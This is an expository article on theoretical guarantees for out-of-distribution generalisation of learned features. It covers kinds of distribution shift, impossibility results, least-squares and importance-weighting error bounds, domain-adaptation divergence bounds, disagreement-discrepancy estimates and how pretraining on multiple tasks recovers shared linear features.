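# Theoretical guarantees that learned features generalise out of distribution

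## Background: features, distribution shift and what a guarantee states

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the problem of making a machine-learning model work on inputs that differ systematically from its training data. A classifier trained on satellite images of North America, for example, usually becomes less accurate when it is used on images of Africa. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) describes a network trained first on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, and then on CIFAR-10, a smaller set with ten everyday categories. The network labelled 98% of new CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 82% of the images in STL, a separate collection with much the same categories. Theorists study when one can prove in advance that such a drop will stay small. Much of their work concerns features,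 the intermediate quantities that a model computes from the raw input before it makes a prediction.

### Risks, feature maps and heads

Write P_id for the distribution that supplies the labelled training data, pairs (x, y) of an input and its label, and P_ood for the distribution at test time. The first is the in-distribution (ID) case, the other the out-of-distribution (OOD) case. A loss function ℓ puts a number on each mistake, and the risk of a predictor f is its average loss:

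L_id(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)] for (x, y) from P_id, and L_ood(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)] for (x, y) from P_ood.

A developer can't compute these averages exactly, because they cover every pair that the distribution could produce, but can compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss on the n available examples. Classical learning theory bounds the gap between the empirical risk and L_id. Distribution shift adds a second gap, between L_id and L_ood, which may not narrow at all with more data from P_id.

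The predictors here have the form f(x) = v·g(x). The feature map g turns an input of d numbers into a vector of k numbers, and the head v takes a weighted sum of those. In a deep network, g is every layer before the last. In the linear theory, g(x) = Bx for a k-by-d matrix B, so f(x) = w·x with w = Bᵀv, and w must be a linear combination of the k rows of B. Kumar and colleagues suggest picturing d as about 10,000 and k as about 100. At those sizes, once B has been learned in earlier training, only 100 numbers have to be estimated from the labelled data instead of 10,000.

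### Three ways in which a distribution can change

The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors as p(x)p(y|x) or as p(y)p(x|y), and the standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

Under covariate shift, the input distribution p(x) changes while p(y|x), the relation between input and label, stays the same. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier trained on photographs and tested on cartoons. The images look different, but a cartoon of a cat is still labelled "cat".

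Under label shift, p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia detector trained on data where 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it suddenly finds pneumonia in 5% of patients. More patients are sick, but the disease looks the same on an X-ray. Label shift usually changes p(y|x) too. A cough is weak evidence of pneumonia in an ordinary month but much stronger evidence during an epidemic, so a detector that still uses the old base rate will tend to underestimate the probability of disease.

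The third possibility is concept shift, where the label rule itself changes. Names for soft drinks vary across the United States, so the right label for the same bottle depends on the region. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) mentions a more serious case, in which a radiologist might have labelled patchy ground-glass opacity in a chest X-ray as bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and as COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

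The kind of shift to expect depends on the data. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), covariate shift is common in computer vision, where people label different images consistently. In tabular data, such as income records, the label rule often changes because variables that influence the label are missing from the table. A theorem that assumes covariate shift is therefore more likely to apply to photographs than to census records.

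### Why there is no guarantee without assumptions

Suppose every training input lies in some region A and every test input lies outside it. Let f be a rule that assigns each input the label 0 or 1, and let f′ be a second rule that agrees with f inside A and reverses its labels everywhere else. The two rules produce identical training sets, however large, so a learning algorithm returns the same predictor in either case. On the test inputs, that predictor's error rates under f and f′ add up to 1, so it is wrong at least half the time under at least one of them. Covariate shift holds in both cases, since neither rule changes between training and test.

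*Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a company developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. Because healthy older men seldom give blood samples, the company used university students as the healthy group. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or alcohol consumption, so it was unclear how it would classify a healthy man of seventy.

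*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proved that unlabelled test inputs are not enough to guarantee low test error, even when covariate shift is combined with either similar input distributions or the existence of a single classifier that does well on both distributions. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the constructions. Training inputs sit at the odd multiples of a small number ξ between 0 and 1, all with label 0, and test inputs sit at the even multiples, all with label 1. The two sets of points interleave, so every interval holds nearly the same share of each. The available classifiers are thresholds, which assign 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. One threshold is perfect on the training distribution and another is perfect on the test distribution, but the threshold that fits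 the training data misclassifies at least a fraction 1 − ξ of the test inputs.

For numerical labels the damage depends on which functions one is willing to consider. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, take pairs of functions that agree on every training input and ask how far apart they can be at a distance of at most r from those inputs:

- For linear functions the answer is zero.
- For functions whose slope never exceeds L it is 2Lr, because one function can climb at slope L while the other falls.
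- For functions that merely never decrease it is infinite.

The zero for linear functions holds only if the training inputs vary in every direction, a condition that matters a great deal for learned features. If the inputs all lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, the weight vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) give the same predictions on the axis and different predictions everywhere off it. The theory of Kumar and colleagues covers the case where the training inputs span only part of the space.

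The usual measures of change in the label rule, p(y|x), are also poorly defined outside the support of the training distribution, which is roughly the region where its inputs can fall. In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2026) point out that training data do not determine p(y|x) there, so these measures take arbitrary values. Saying that the rule "stays the same" at such an input is therefore purely a stipulation. Chen and Xia instead pair test inputs with nearby training inputs and compare the labels within each pair. This makes the change measurable from samples, though the error bound they derive from it requires a predictor that varies smoothly.

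So something has to connect the two distributions. The main candidates are these, and a theorem may use several at once:

- Coverage: the training data vary enough in every direction that matters at test time, which theorists often express through density ratios or divergences between the two distributions.
- A shared low-dimensional feature map: the label depends on the input only through k features, and the same k features serve both distributions.
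- Invariance across environments: some features keep the same relation to the label in several different training distributions, and will keep it in the test distribution as well.
- Structure of the function: the true rule belongs to a class in which agreement on the training inputs forces agreement elsewhere, such as the functions in *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) that continue in a straight line beyond the data.

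### The error of a linear predictor under shift

For linear predictors with squared loss, the whole effect of a shift in the inputs fits into one line of algebra. Assume that the model class is well-specified, meaning that it contains the true relation: some weight vector w⋆ gives y = w⋆·x for every input from either distribution. A learner returns w. Let Δ = w − w⋆ be the error in the weights. On an input x the prediction misses by w·x − w⋆·x = Δ·x, and the squared miss is

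(Δ·x)² = Δᵀ x xᵀ Δ.

The weights do not depend on which test input comes up, so averaging over P_ood affects only the middle of this expression:

L_ood = Δᵀ E[x xᵀ] Δ = Δᵀ Σ_ood Δ.

Σ_ood is the second-moment matrix of the test inputs. Its diagonal holds the mean square of each coordinate, and its other entries hold the mean products of pairs of coordinates. The same derivation with training inputs gives L_id = Δᵀ Σ_id Δ. If the labels also carry random noise that averages to zero at every input, the variance of the noise adds to the loss, and no predictor can remove it.

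The same weights can have a small ID error and a large OOD error. Suppose inputs have two coordinates, with mean squares 1 and 0.01 in training and 1 and 1 at test time, and mean products of zero. For Δ = (0.1, 1), the ID error is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, while the OOD error is 0.01 + 1 = 1.01, about fifty times as large. The training inputs vary little along the second coordinate, so a large error in its weight adds little to the ID error but much more to the OOD error.

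Kumar and colleagues note that when Σ_ood is invertible, the average squared error is also a worst case. It equals the largest squared error over all inputs x with xᵀ Σ_ood⁻¹ x ≤ 1, an ellipsoid whose shape follows the spread of the test inputs. A bound on the average therefore also limits the error on rare inputs inside that ellipsoid.

### Singular values and the largest principal angle

A two-by-two matrix turns the unit circle into an ellipse, and the half-lengths of the ellipse's axes are the singular values of the matrix. If the matrix triples horizontal lengths and halves vertical ones, then σ_max = 3 and σ_min = 0.5. When σ_min = 0, the ellipse collapses to a line segment or a point, because the matrix maps at least one direction to zero.

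For a second-moment matrix the singular values are the mean squares of the inputs along its principal directions. Hence

σ_min(Σ_ood) ‖Δ‖² ≤ L_ood ≤ σ_max(Σ_ood) ‖Δ‖²,

where ‖Δ‖ is the length of Δ. Singular values also measure how firmly the training data pin the weights down. Stack n training inputs, at least as many as there are weights, as the rows of a matrix X. Moving w by a vector of length 1 then changes the list of n training predictions by a vector of length at least σ_min(X). If that number is close to zero, very different weights fit the data about equally well. For random inputs σ_min(X) is itself random, and proofs need a lower bound on it from random-matrix theory.

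Angles matter because the training inputs and the features may each cover only part of the space. Suppose all training inputs lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, as in an illustration by Kumar and colleagues. Suppose also that there is a single feature, so B is an arrow of length 1 from the origin, at an angle θ to the axis. The head is then a single number that scales the arrow to give w. The training data can determine only the horizontal part of w, since the vertical part never affects a training prediction. But if the true weights w⋆ point along the same arrow, getting the horizontal part right makes the vertical part right too. The predictor is then correct on the whole plane, even though the training data cover only one line of it.

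Suppose w⋆ has length 1 and stands at 45° to the axis, while the learned arrow stands at 50°. After the head has matched the horizontal part, the vertical part is wrong by sin 5° / cos 50°, or 0.14. If w⋆ is at 80° and the learned arrow at 85°, the feature map is again off by 5°, but the vertical error is sin 5° / cos 85°, or 1.00, which equals the length of w⋆. The ID error is exactly zero in both cases. The division by cos θ is why the cosine of an angle between features and training data appears in so many of the bounds.

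In more dimensions, two subspaces have several angles between them, called principal angles. For example, a door that stands ajar and the wall it hangs in make an angle of zero along the hinge, and their largest principal angle is the angle between the door and the wall. In general, let the columns of E be perpendicular unit vectors that span one subspace, and let the columns of F be the same for the other. The smallest singular value of EᵀF is then the cosine of the largest principal angle. When that cosine is zero, the subspace of lower dimension (or either one, if the dimensions are equal) contains a direction perpendicular to everything in the other.

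### How to read a guarantee

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, records three things for each theory: the quantity it controls, the assumptions under which it does so, and the phenomena it does not cover. For OOD results, the assumptions deserve the closest look, for the reasons above.

The conclusion often takes the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most ε". The probability refers to the random draw of the training sample. With δ = 0.05, at least 95% of the training sets that one might draw lead to a predictor that satisfies the bound, and the theorem guarantees nothing for the rest. The size of the error is bounded by ε, so δ is not the share of test inputs on which the model fails. Nor does δ include the chance that the assumptions are false. If the label rule has changed, a theorem that assumes covariate shift guarantees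 nothing, whatever the value of δ.

Lipton and colleagues' result on label shift shows how demanding a guarantee's conditions can be. Their method uses an existing classifier and unlabelled test data to estimate how much more or less frequent each class has become. With k classes, n labelled training examples and m unlabelled test examples, their error bound holds with probability at least 1 − 3k/n¹⁰ − 2k/m¹⁰, which is practically 1 for any reasonably sized sample. But the theorem also requires n > 80 log n / σ_min², where σ_min is computed from the classifier's confusion matrix, a table of how often each prediction occurs together with each true class. For a perfect classifier, σ_min equals the frequency of the rarest class. This is 0.001 in the pneumonia example, so the theorem requires roughly 1.7 billion labelled X-rays. Lipton and colleagues report accurate estimates on far smaller image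 data sets, so the condition probably reflects slack in the proof more than a limit of the method.

An upper bound guarantees that the error is no larger than a certain value, though the true error may be much smaller. A lower bound proves that the error is at least a certain size, so it can show that a method fails. Comparing two methods' upper bounds does not show which has the lower error, because the higher bound may just be looser. Proving that one method beats another requires an upper bound on its error that is below a lower bound on the other's. Kumar and colleagues give such bounds for linear probing, which trains only the head on a frozen feature map, and fine-tuning, which trains the head and the feature map together.

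An asymptotic result describes what happens in a limit. In one theorem by Kumar and colleagues, the OOD error of linear probing divided by that of fine-tuning tends to zero, under certain conditions, as the pretrained feature map approaches the ideal one. This alone does not establish how close is close enough for a particular network. Other asymptotic results let the number of examples and the number of dimensions grow together at a fixed ratio. They can give the limiting error exactly rather than only bounding it, but for a finite data set the formula is an approximation whose accuracy needs a separate check.

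## When the training data cover the test inputs

The formula L_ood = Δᵀ Σ_ood Δ gives the test error caused by an error Δ in the weights. If Δ comes from noisy labels, one can calculate its typical size, and therefore the OOD error to expect from a particular training set. Assume the feature map is fixed, and let x now stand for its output, a vector of k numbers. The labels follow y = w⋆·x + ε, where the noise ε has mean zero and variance σ² and is independent across examples.

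### The expected error of least squares

Least squares picks the weights with the smallest sum of squared errors on the training set. With the n training vectors as the rows of X, the labels in a vector y and the noise in a vector ε, the solution is

ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy = w⋆ + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε.

So Δ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε. The noise terms are independent, which means that E[εεᵀ] is σ² times the identity matrix, and hence

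E[ΔΔᵀ] = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ (σ²I) X(XᵀX)⁻¹ = σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹.

Lei, Hu and Lee (2021), in *Near-Optimal Linear Regression under Distribution Shift*, build their estimators on this covariance. To get from weights to predictions, note that ΔᵀΣ_oodΔ equals tr(Σ_ood ΔΔᵀ), where the trace tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The expected excess OOD error is therefore

σ² tr(Σ_ood (XᵀX)⁻¹).

It is an excess over σ², the part of the error that comes from noise in the test labels.

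Suppose two uncorrelated features have mean zero and training variances 1 and 0.01, with n = 100 and σ² = 1. If the sample matches the distribution closely, XᵀX is about diag(100, 1) and its inverse is about diag(0.01, 1). In distribution, the excess error is 1 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.02, which equals kσ²/n. If both variances are 1 at test time, it is 1 × 0.01 + 1 × 1 = 1.01. The weight errors (0.1, 1) in the earlier numerical example were each one standard deviation in this setting. More data helps because both errors shrink in proportion to 1/n, but reducing the OOD error to 0.02 would take 5,050 examples instead of 100.

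The formula holds only when XᵀX is invertible, so it does not cover test directions that are absent from the training data. When k is comparable to n, XᵀX/n can differ a lot from Σ_id, so one needs the exact formulas from high-dimensional theory.

### Density ratios and importance weighting

Plain least squares minimises an average over the training distribution, although the average that matters is over the test distribution. Importance weighting corrects for this with the density ratio ρ(x) = p_ood(x)/p_id(x), which is how many times more common an input is at test time than in training. Under covariate shift, and provided that p_id is positive wherever p_ood is,

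L_ood = ∫ ℓ p_ood = ∫ ℓ ρ p_id = E_id[ρℓ].

Multiplying each training loss by ρ therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the OOD risk.

Whether reweighting the training data is worthwhile depends on whether the model is well-specified. Suppose the truth is y = x² but the model is y = wx. In training, 90% of inputs are 1 and 10% are 2, and at test time the shares swap. As the training data grow, least squares converges to w = 1.31, which is best for the training distribution but has a mean squared error of 1.73 at test time. The best w for the test distribution is 1.97, with an error of 0.10. Weighting the ones by 1/9 and the twos by 9 makes least squares converge to this value.

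Now suppose the truth is y = 2x plus noise. Both versions converge to w = 2, so the weights correct nothing. Here they roughly triple the variance, because the estimate now depends mostly on a tenth of the examples.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a general version of this contrast. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters under which the observed labels are most probable, and for a linear model with Gaussian noise it coincides with least squares. The theorem uses the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how precisely inputs from a given distribution determine the parameters. Write I_id and I_ood for the two versions and d for the number of parameters. Once n is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the excess OOD risk of plain, unweighted maximum likelihood is at most a constant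 times

tr(I_ood I_id⁻¹) log(d/δ) / n.

For linear regression with unit noise, the Fisher information is the second-moment matrix, so this is the trace formula again, up to constants and a logarithm. Ge and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. For any algorithm, there is a true parameter vector for which the expected excess risk is at least tr(I_ood I_id⁻¹)/(50n). So no method that learns from the same labelled data, including weighting, can improve on plain maximum likelihood here by more than a constant or logarithmic factor.

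In one of their examples, the d input variables are standard normal in training, and at test time they have variance s² and means shifted by a vector α. The trace is then ‖α‖² + s²d. With 100 input variables and s = 1, shifting every mean by one standard deviation only doubles the error bound, from 100/n to 200/n. The density ratio is unbounded in this example, but the theorem does not require it to be bounded. The theorem does require a sample size that grows like d³ when the mean shift is large, though the exact formula for least squares has no such condition.

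Ge and colleagues show that when a model is misspecified, maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong parameters, while weighted maximum likelihood converges to the right ones if the density ratio is bounded. They argue that large modern models are flexible enough to be approximately well-specified, which would favour the unweighted method. But their theorem requires I_id to be invertible, so the training inputs must determine every parameter. Very large networks usually fail that condition, so the argument is more convincing for a small head on good features than for a whole network.

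Weighting also requires knowing the ratios ρ. Lei and colleagues suggest pooling equal numbers of unlabelled training and test inputs and fitting a regression to predict whether an input came from the test set (1) or the training set (0). The ideal prediction is a(x) = p_ood(x)/(p_id(x) + p_ood(x)), so ρ = a/(1 − a). For example, an input with a = 0.9 gets a weight of 9.

### The lowest error that any method can guarantee

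A minimax result identifies the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve over a class of problems. Lei and colleagues derive one for linear regression, assuming the learner knows Σ_ood, for instance from unlabelled test inputs, and an upper bound r on the length of the true weight vector. In the simplest case, the training and test second-moment matrices share their principal directions. In a direction where test inputs have mean square t, the researchers' estimator then multiplies the least-squares weight by 1 − c/√t, or by zero if that is negative, where c depends on r and the noise. It therefore gives up accuracy in directions where test inputs vary little. In the two-feature example with r = 1, it halves both weights, and the worst-case error falls from 1.01 to 0.50. No other method, linear or not, can improve on the estimator's worst-case error by more than a factor of 1.25.

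Ridge regression, which penalises long weight vectors, ignores the test distribution and shrinks the weights most in directions where the training inputs vary least. Lei and colleagues construct a problem where ridge's worst-case error is larger than their estimator's by a factor of order d^(1/4). But they also prove that, for any test distribution, ridge has the lowest average error of any linear method if the true weights come from a Gaussian that favours no direction. Adapting a linear method to the test inputs can therefore reduce the worst-case error, but not the average error over such weights.

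Density ratios lead to simpler bounds. If ρ never exceeds B, then for any direction v

E_ood[(v·x)²] = E_id[ρ (v·x)²] ≤ B E_id[(v·x)²],

so the training inputs have at least 1/B of the test inputs' mean square in every direction. It follows that tr(Σ_ood Σ_id⁻¹) ≤ kB, and the excess error of least squares is at most about σ²kB/n. In effect, the shift divides the sample size by B.

*Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (Ma, Pathak and Wainwright, 2022) extends this to kernel regression, which combines a possibly infinite list of fixed features and uses a norm to measure the roughness of the resulting function. Kernel ridge regression minimises the training error plus a penalty on the squared norm. With k features, its error is at most of order σ²kB log n/n. With infinitely many features whose influence shrinks steadily, the error falls more slowly, for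 example as (σ²B log n/n)^(2/3). Lower bounds match both rates up to the logarithm. The method needs only the bound B, not the density ratios themselves. B sets the strength of the penalty, which should be weaker for larger shifts.

Constraining the norm of the learned function can fail under a shift, although it seems safer. Suppose the true function has norm 1, and the learner minimises the training error over all functions with norm at most 1. This method is optimal without a shift, but Ma and colleagues construct shifts, with B growing like n^(2/3), where its worst-case error never falls below a positive constant while that of kernel ridge regression tends to zero. The constrained method finds the permitted function that fits best on the training inputs, which can be far from the one that fits best on the test inputs. In the paper's simulations, the well-tuned ridge estimate had a norm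 far above 1, and the norm grew with B.

When ρ is unbounded but its mean square over training inputs is at most V², Ma and colleagues reweight the examples and cap the weights at √(nV²), so that a few rare inputs cannot dominate the fit. V² then replaces B in the rates, with extra logarithmic factors. *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2023) extends such results from squared loss to a broad family of losses, including those for classification and quantile estimation.

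Density ratios can still be a crude measure of coverage. If the inputs in the two-feature example are Gaussian, both B and V² are infinite, although the excess error is only 1.01. For a well-specified linear model with fixed features, the excess error depends on the input distributions only through their second moments.

### A bound that allows the labels to change

All these results assume that the label rule stays the same. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, drop that assumption for classification with two classes. One of their motivating cases is a spam filter trained on the email of existing users and then given to a new one. Let H be the set of available classifiers and let L be the error rate. Then every h in H satisfies

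L_ood(h) ≤ L_id(h) + ½ d_HΔH + λ.

- L_id(h) is the error on the training distribution.
- d_HΔH is a divergence between the two input distributions. Take any two classifiers in H and compare how often they disagree on training inputs with how often they disagree on test inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap over all such pairs.
- λ is the best joint error, the smallest value of L_id(h) + L_ood(h) that any single classifier in H achieves.

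To prove the bound, let h⋆ be the classifier that attains λ. If h is wrong on a test input, then either h⋆ is wrong too or h and h⋆ disagree, so L_ood(h) is at most L_ood(h⋆) plus the rate of disagreement on test inputs. By the definition of the divergence, this disagreement rate exceeds the one on training inputs by at most ½ d_HΔH. On training inputs, h and h⋆ disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most L_id(h) + L_id(h⋆). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

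Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the divergence, but the estimate adds a sampling term of

4 √((2D log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m),

where m is the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution and D is the VC dimension, a measure of the flexibility of H. Linear classifiers on 100 features have D = 101. With δ = 0.05 and m = 10,000 the term is about 1.8, which is useless for an error rate that cannot exceed 1. A million inputs from each distribution bring it down to 0.22.

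λ is a larger difficulty because nobody can estimate it without test labels. In the interleaved example from the impossibility theorems, the training error is zero and the divergence is tiny, so λ must account for nearly all of the test error. For the spam filter, a small λ means that one classifier could serve both groups of users, which is plausible if people mostly agree on what spam is. Ben-David and colleagues also show how to train on a weighted mix of old examples and a few messages labelled by the new user. Giving the new messages a share α of the weight multiplies the shift terms, ½ d_HΔH + λ, by 1 − α.

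### How matching features can increase the error

The bound inspired a family of methods that train a feature map to make training and test inputs indistinguishable, while keeping the training error low. This drives down L_id and the divergence but leaves λ uncontrolled. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example with a single input x:

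- Training inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −½.
- Test inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 1½.

A classifier that outputs 1 between −½ and 1½ is perfect on both distributions, so λ = 0. Suppose the feature map adds 1 to the training inputs and subtracts 1 from the test inputs. Both sets become uniform between 0 and 1, so the divergence is zero. But a feature value above ½ now means label 1 in training and label 0 at test time, and a value below ½ means the reverse. Whatever a classifier outputs for a given value is right for one distribution and wrong for the other, so its two error rates add up to 1. A classifier that is perfect in training is therefore wrong on every test input. The original problem was covariate shift, and the feature map turned it into one where the label rule changes.

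This can also happen in a less contrived way, when class frequencies differ. In the pneumonia example, 0.1% of patients have pneumonia in an ordinary month and 5% in January. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both months, any classifier that uses them predicts pneumonia at the same rate in both, so its two error rates add up to at least 4.9 percentage points. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) proves more generally that when class frequencies differ, the lower bound on the joint error rises as the feature distributions become more similar.

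The unlabelled inputs also do not show which of several matching features to use. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) considers a square with training inputs in the upper-left and lower-right quadrants and test inputs in the other two. Each coordinate on its own has the same distribution in both sets, so the features "right" and "lower" both match perfectly. If the label is 1 on the right-hand side, both features also predict it perfectly in training, but "lower" is wrong on every test input.

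### Bounding the error with unlabelled test inputs

The divergence of Ben-David and colleagues covers the worst pair of classifiers in H, although a developer usually cares about one trained classifier. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, therefore fix that classifier, h, and define its disagreement discrepancy with another classifier h′ as their rate of disagreement on test inputs minus their rate on training inputs. If h′ is the true label rule, disagreement is the same thing as error, so

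L_ood(h) = L_id(h) + disc(h, true labels).

The last term is unknown. Rosenfeld and Garg replace it with the discrepancy of a critic, a second classifier trained to agree with h on training inputs and disagree with it on test inputs. The critic is linear, and it takes as input either the network's features or its logits, the scores that the network computes for each class. The developer then measures the error of h and the critic's discrepancy on held-out data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

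L_ood(h) ≤ measured error + measured discrepancy + √((n_id + 4n_ood) log(1/δ) / (2 n_id n_ood)),

where n_id and n_ood are the numbers of held-out inputs. Because the critic is fixed before this measurement, no VC dimension enters. With 10,000 inputs of each kind and δ = 0.01, the sampling term is 0.034.

The word "almost" in the title refers to the assumption that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labels. The argument for it is that the critic is trained specifically to make h fail, and the true labels were not chosen for that purpose. A very complicated label rule could still violate it. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself apart from sampling error, so the theorem mostly restates the bound as a condition that is easier to judge. This condition also helps predict where the bound will fail. For example, if training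 makes the two sets of features indistinguishable, no critic can achieve a large discrepancy, even if the true error is large.

They tested the bound on 11 image data sets with δ = 0.01. For networks without such feature matching, the bound computed from logits held in 98.9% of cases and was off by 15 percentage points on average. The bound computed from the full features always held but was off by 28 points. Four existing methods for estimating accuracy were off by only 7 to 11 points on average, but they underestimated the error in 70% to 88% of cases. With feature matching, the logit bound held in only 75% of cases.

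The critic's training is also flawed. Disagreement jumps between 0 and 1, so gradient methods have to use a smooth substitute. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that with more than two classes, Rosenfeld and Garg's substitute can miss the largest discrepancy even with unlimited data. The best critic disagrees with h wherever an input is more common at test time than in training, but with ten classes, the substitute favours agreement wherever the training density is between 56% and 100% of the test density. The resulting discrepancy is too small, so the bound may be too low. The paper proposes another loss, which gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 cases. For small δ, though, the bound failed more often than its guarantee allows with either loss. This may be partly because the experiments included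 networks trained to match features.

### Predicting OOD accuracy in practice

Many other methods predict OOD accuracy from unlabelled test inputs without claiming a bound. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares ten of them on 29 test sets, using 1,444 trained models. Rosenfeld and Garg's bound is not among the ten. The benchmark measures how well each method ranks the models, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for no relation and −1 for a reversed ranking. Yu and colleagues call a method effective on a test set if its correlation exceeds 0.7.

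| Test set | What changes | Average correlation | Effective methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial image corruption | 0.746 | 9 of 10 |
| NICO++ | Image background | 0.705 | 9 of 10 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Year and region | 0.435 | 4 of 10 |
| iWildCam (wildlife photographs) | Camera location | 0.328 | 0 of 10 |
| CelebA (faces) | Demographic group | 0.042 | 0 of 10 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Demographic group | −0.248 | 1 of 10 |

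Earlier studies mostly used artificial corruptions, where the methods do best. The result for NICO++ fits the theory, since the dataset's shift is mainly a covariate shift. On the satellite images, one simple method reached 0.964. It counts the test inputs that the model classifies with confidence above a threshold set on training-like data.

The same method scored only 0.392 on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the test group is blond men. Most blond people in the training set are women, so models learn to use sex to predict hair colour and then misclassify blond men with high confidence. To check this explanation, Yu and colleagues split another data set, PACS, by object category, which creates subgroups without such a misleading feature. The five methods they tried on PACS worked about as well as usual.

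## How pretraining can recover features shared by both distributions

The least-squares formulas treat the feature map as fixed. In practice, a model usually learns it during pretraining, when it trains on a large data set before anyone labels examples for the task of interest. If pretraining misses a feature that matters later, a head trained on frozen features can't recover it. Whether pretraining misses such a feature depends on the pretraining data, and for linear models this dependence is fairly well understood.

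### Tasks that share a feature map

Suppose the pretraining data come from T regression tasks, and the labels of task t follow

y = a_t·B⋆x + ε.

All tasks share the k-by-d matrix B⋆, but each task has its own head a_t. *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of ImageNet photographs, where each task is to decide whether an image belongs to one particular class.

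Task t has the weight vector w_t = B⋆ᵀa_t. Put the T weight vectors into the rows of a T-by-d matrix W, and the heads into the rows of a T-by-k matrix A. Then

W = AB⋆.

Every row of W is a linear combination of the k rows of B⋆, so W has rank at most k, however many tasks there are. If A has rank k, every row of B⋆ is also a linear combination of the rows of W, so the two matrices have the same row space. If we knew W, we could therefore compute the feature space from its singular value decomposition. This does not determine B⋆ itself, because multiplying B⋆ by any invertible matrix and adjusting the heads to compensate leaves every label unchanged. The ambiguity is harmless, since a new head can make the same adjustment. The true weight vector of any further task with these features also lies in this row space, whichever distribution its inputs come from.

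Rank k means that the tasks together depend on every shared feature. This condition is called task diversity. Suppose there are two features, and the rows of B⋆ are perpendicular and have length 1. Half the tasks have the head (1, s) and the other half have (1, −s). The singular values of A, and hence of W, are then √T and s√T. If s = 0, task diversity fails because no label depends on the second feature. That feature could be any direction perpendicular to the first, and no algorithm can find it, as Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan point out in *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* (2020).

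If s is small but not zero, the second feature can be recovered in principle, but is easily lost in noise. The learner has only W + E, an estimate of W with error E. Perturbation lemmas for singular vectors bound the sine of the largest principal angle between the true and estimated feature spaces by roughly σ_max(E)/σ_k(W). This bound is ten times as large at s = 0.1 as at s = 1. Sampling error usually shrinks like one over the square root of the sample size, so reducing the bound to its value at s = 1 takes about 100 times as much data.

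In *Features are fate*, Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2025) study the extreme case of pretraining on a single task. They train a deep linear network, which multiplies several weight matrices with no nonlinearity in between, from very small initial weights. Although the layers are wide enough to carry all d input directions, the learned feature map has rank one and keeps only the direction of the task's weight vector. Suppose a new task has a weight vector at an angle θ to the old one, both of length 1. A head on the frozen features then has an expected error of at least sin²θ, however many labels are available. At 30° that is a quarter of the variance of the noiseless labels, while the error of a model trained from scratch tends to zero as the number of labels grows. The inputs have the same distribution in both tasks, so comparing them would not reveal the problem.

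### How much pretraining data it takes

Du and colleagues assume n labelled examples from each of the T pretraining tasks and m from a new task. The learner fits one feature map and T heads jointly by least squares, then freezes the map and fits a head for the new task. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected excess error on the new task is at most a constant times

σ² ( kd log(κn) / (cnT) + (k + log(1/δ)) / m ).

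The first term is the error from an imperfect feature map, and all nT pretraining examples help reduce it. Earlier theory assumed only that the tasks were drawn at random from some distribution, and its bound on this error fell as 1/√T regardless of the number of examples per task. The second term is the error from estimating k head weights. κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest mean square of the pretraining inputs, taken over all directions and tasks. It has little effect on the bound because it appears inside a logarithm.

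Kumar and colleagues use d = 10,000 and k = 100 as illustrative sizes. With these sizes, 200 pretraining tasks of 50,000 examples each, m = 1,000 and c = 1, each term is 0.1σ², ignoring constants and logarithms, for a total of 0.2σ². Least squares from scratch has an error of about σ²d/m, so it would need about 50,000 labels on the new task to match that total.

The number c measures how well the pretraining inputs cover the new task's inputs. In every direction, each pretraining task's inputs must have a mean square at least c times that of the new task's inputs, though the theorem still holds if only a constant fraction of the pretraining tasks meet this condition. If the density ratio of new to pretraining inputs never exceeds 10, for example, c is at least 0.1. A smaller c proportionally reduces the effective pretraining sample size, much as poor coverage reduced the effective labelled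 sample size for fixed features.

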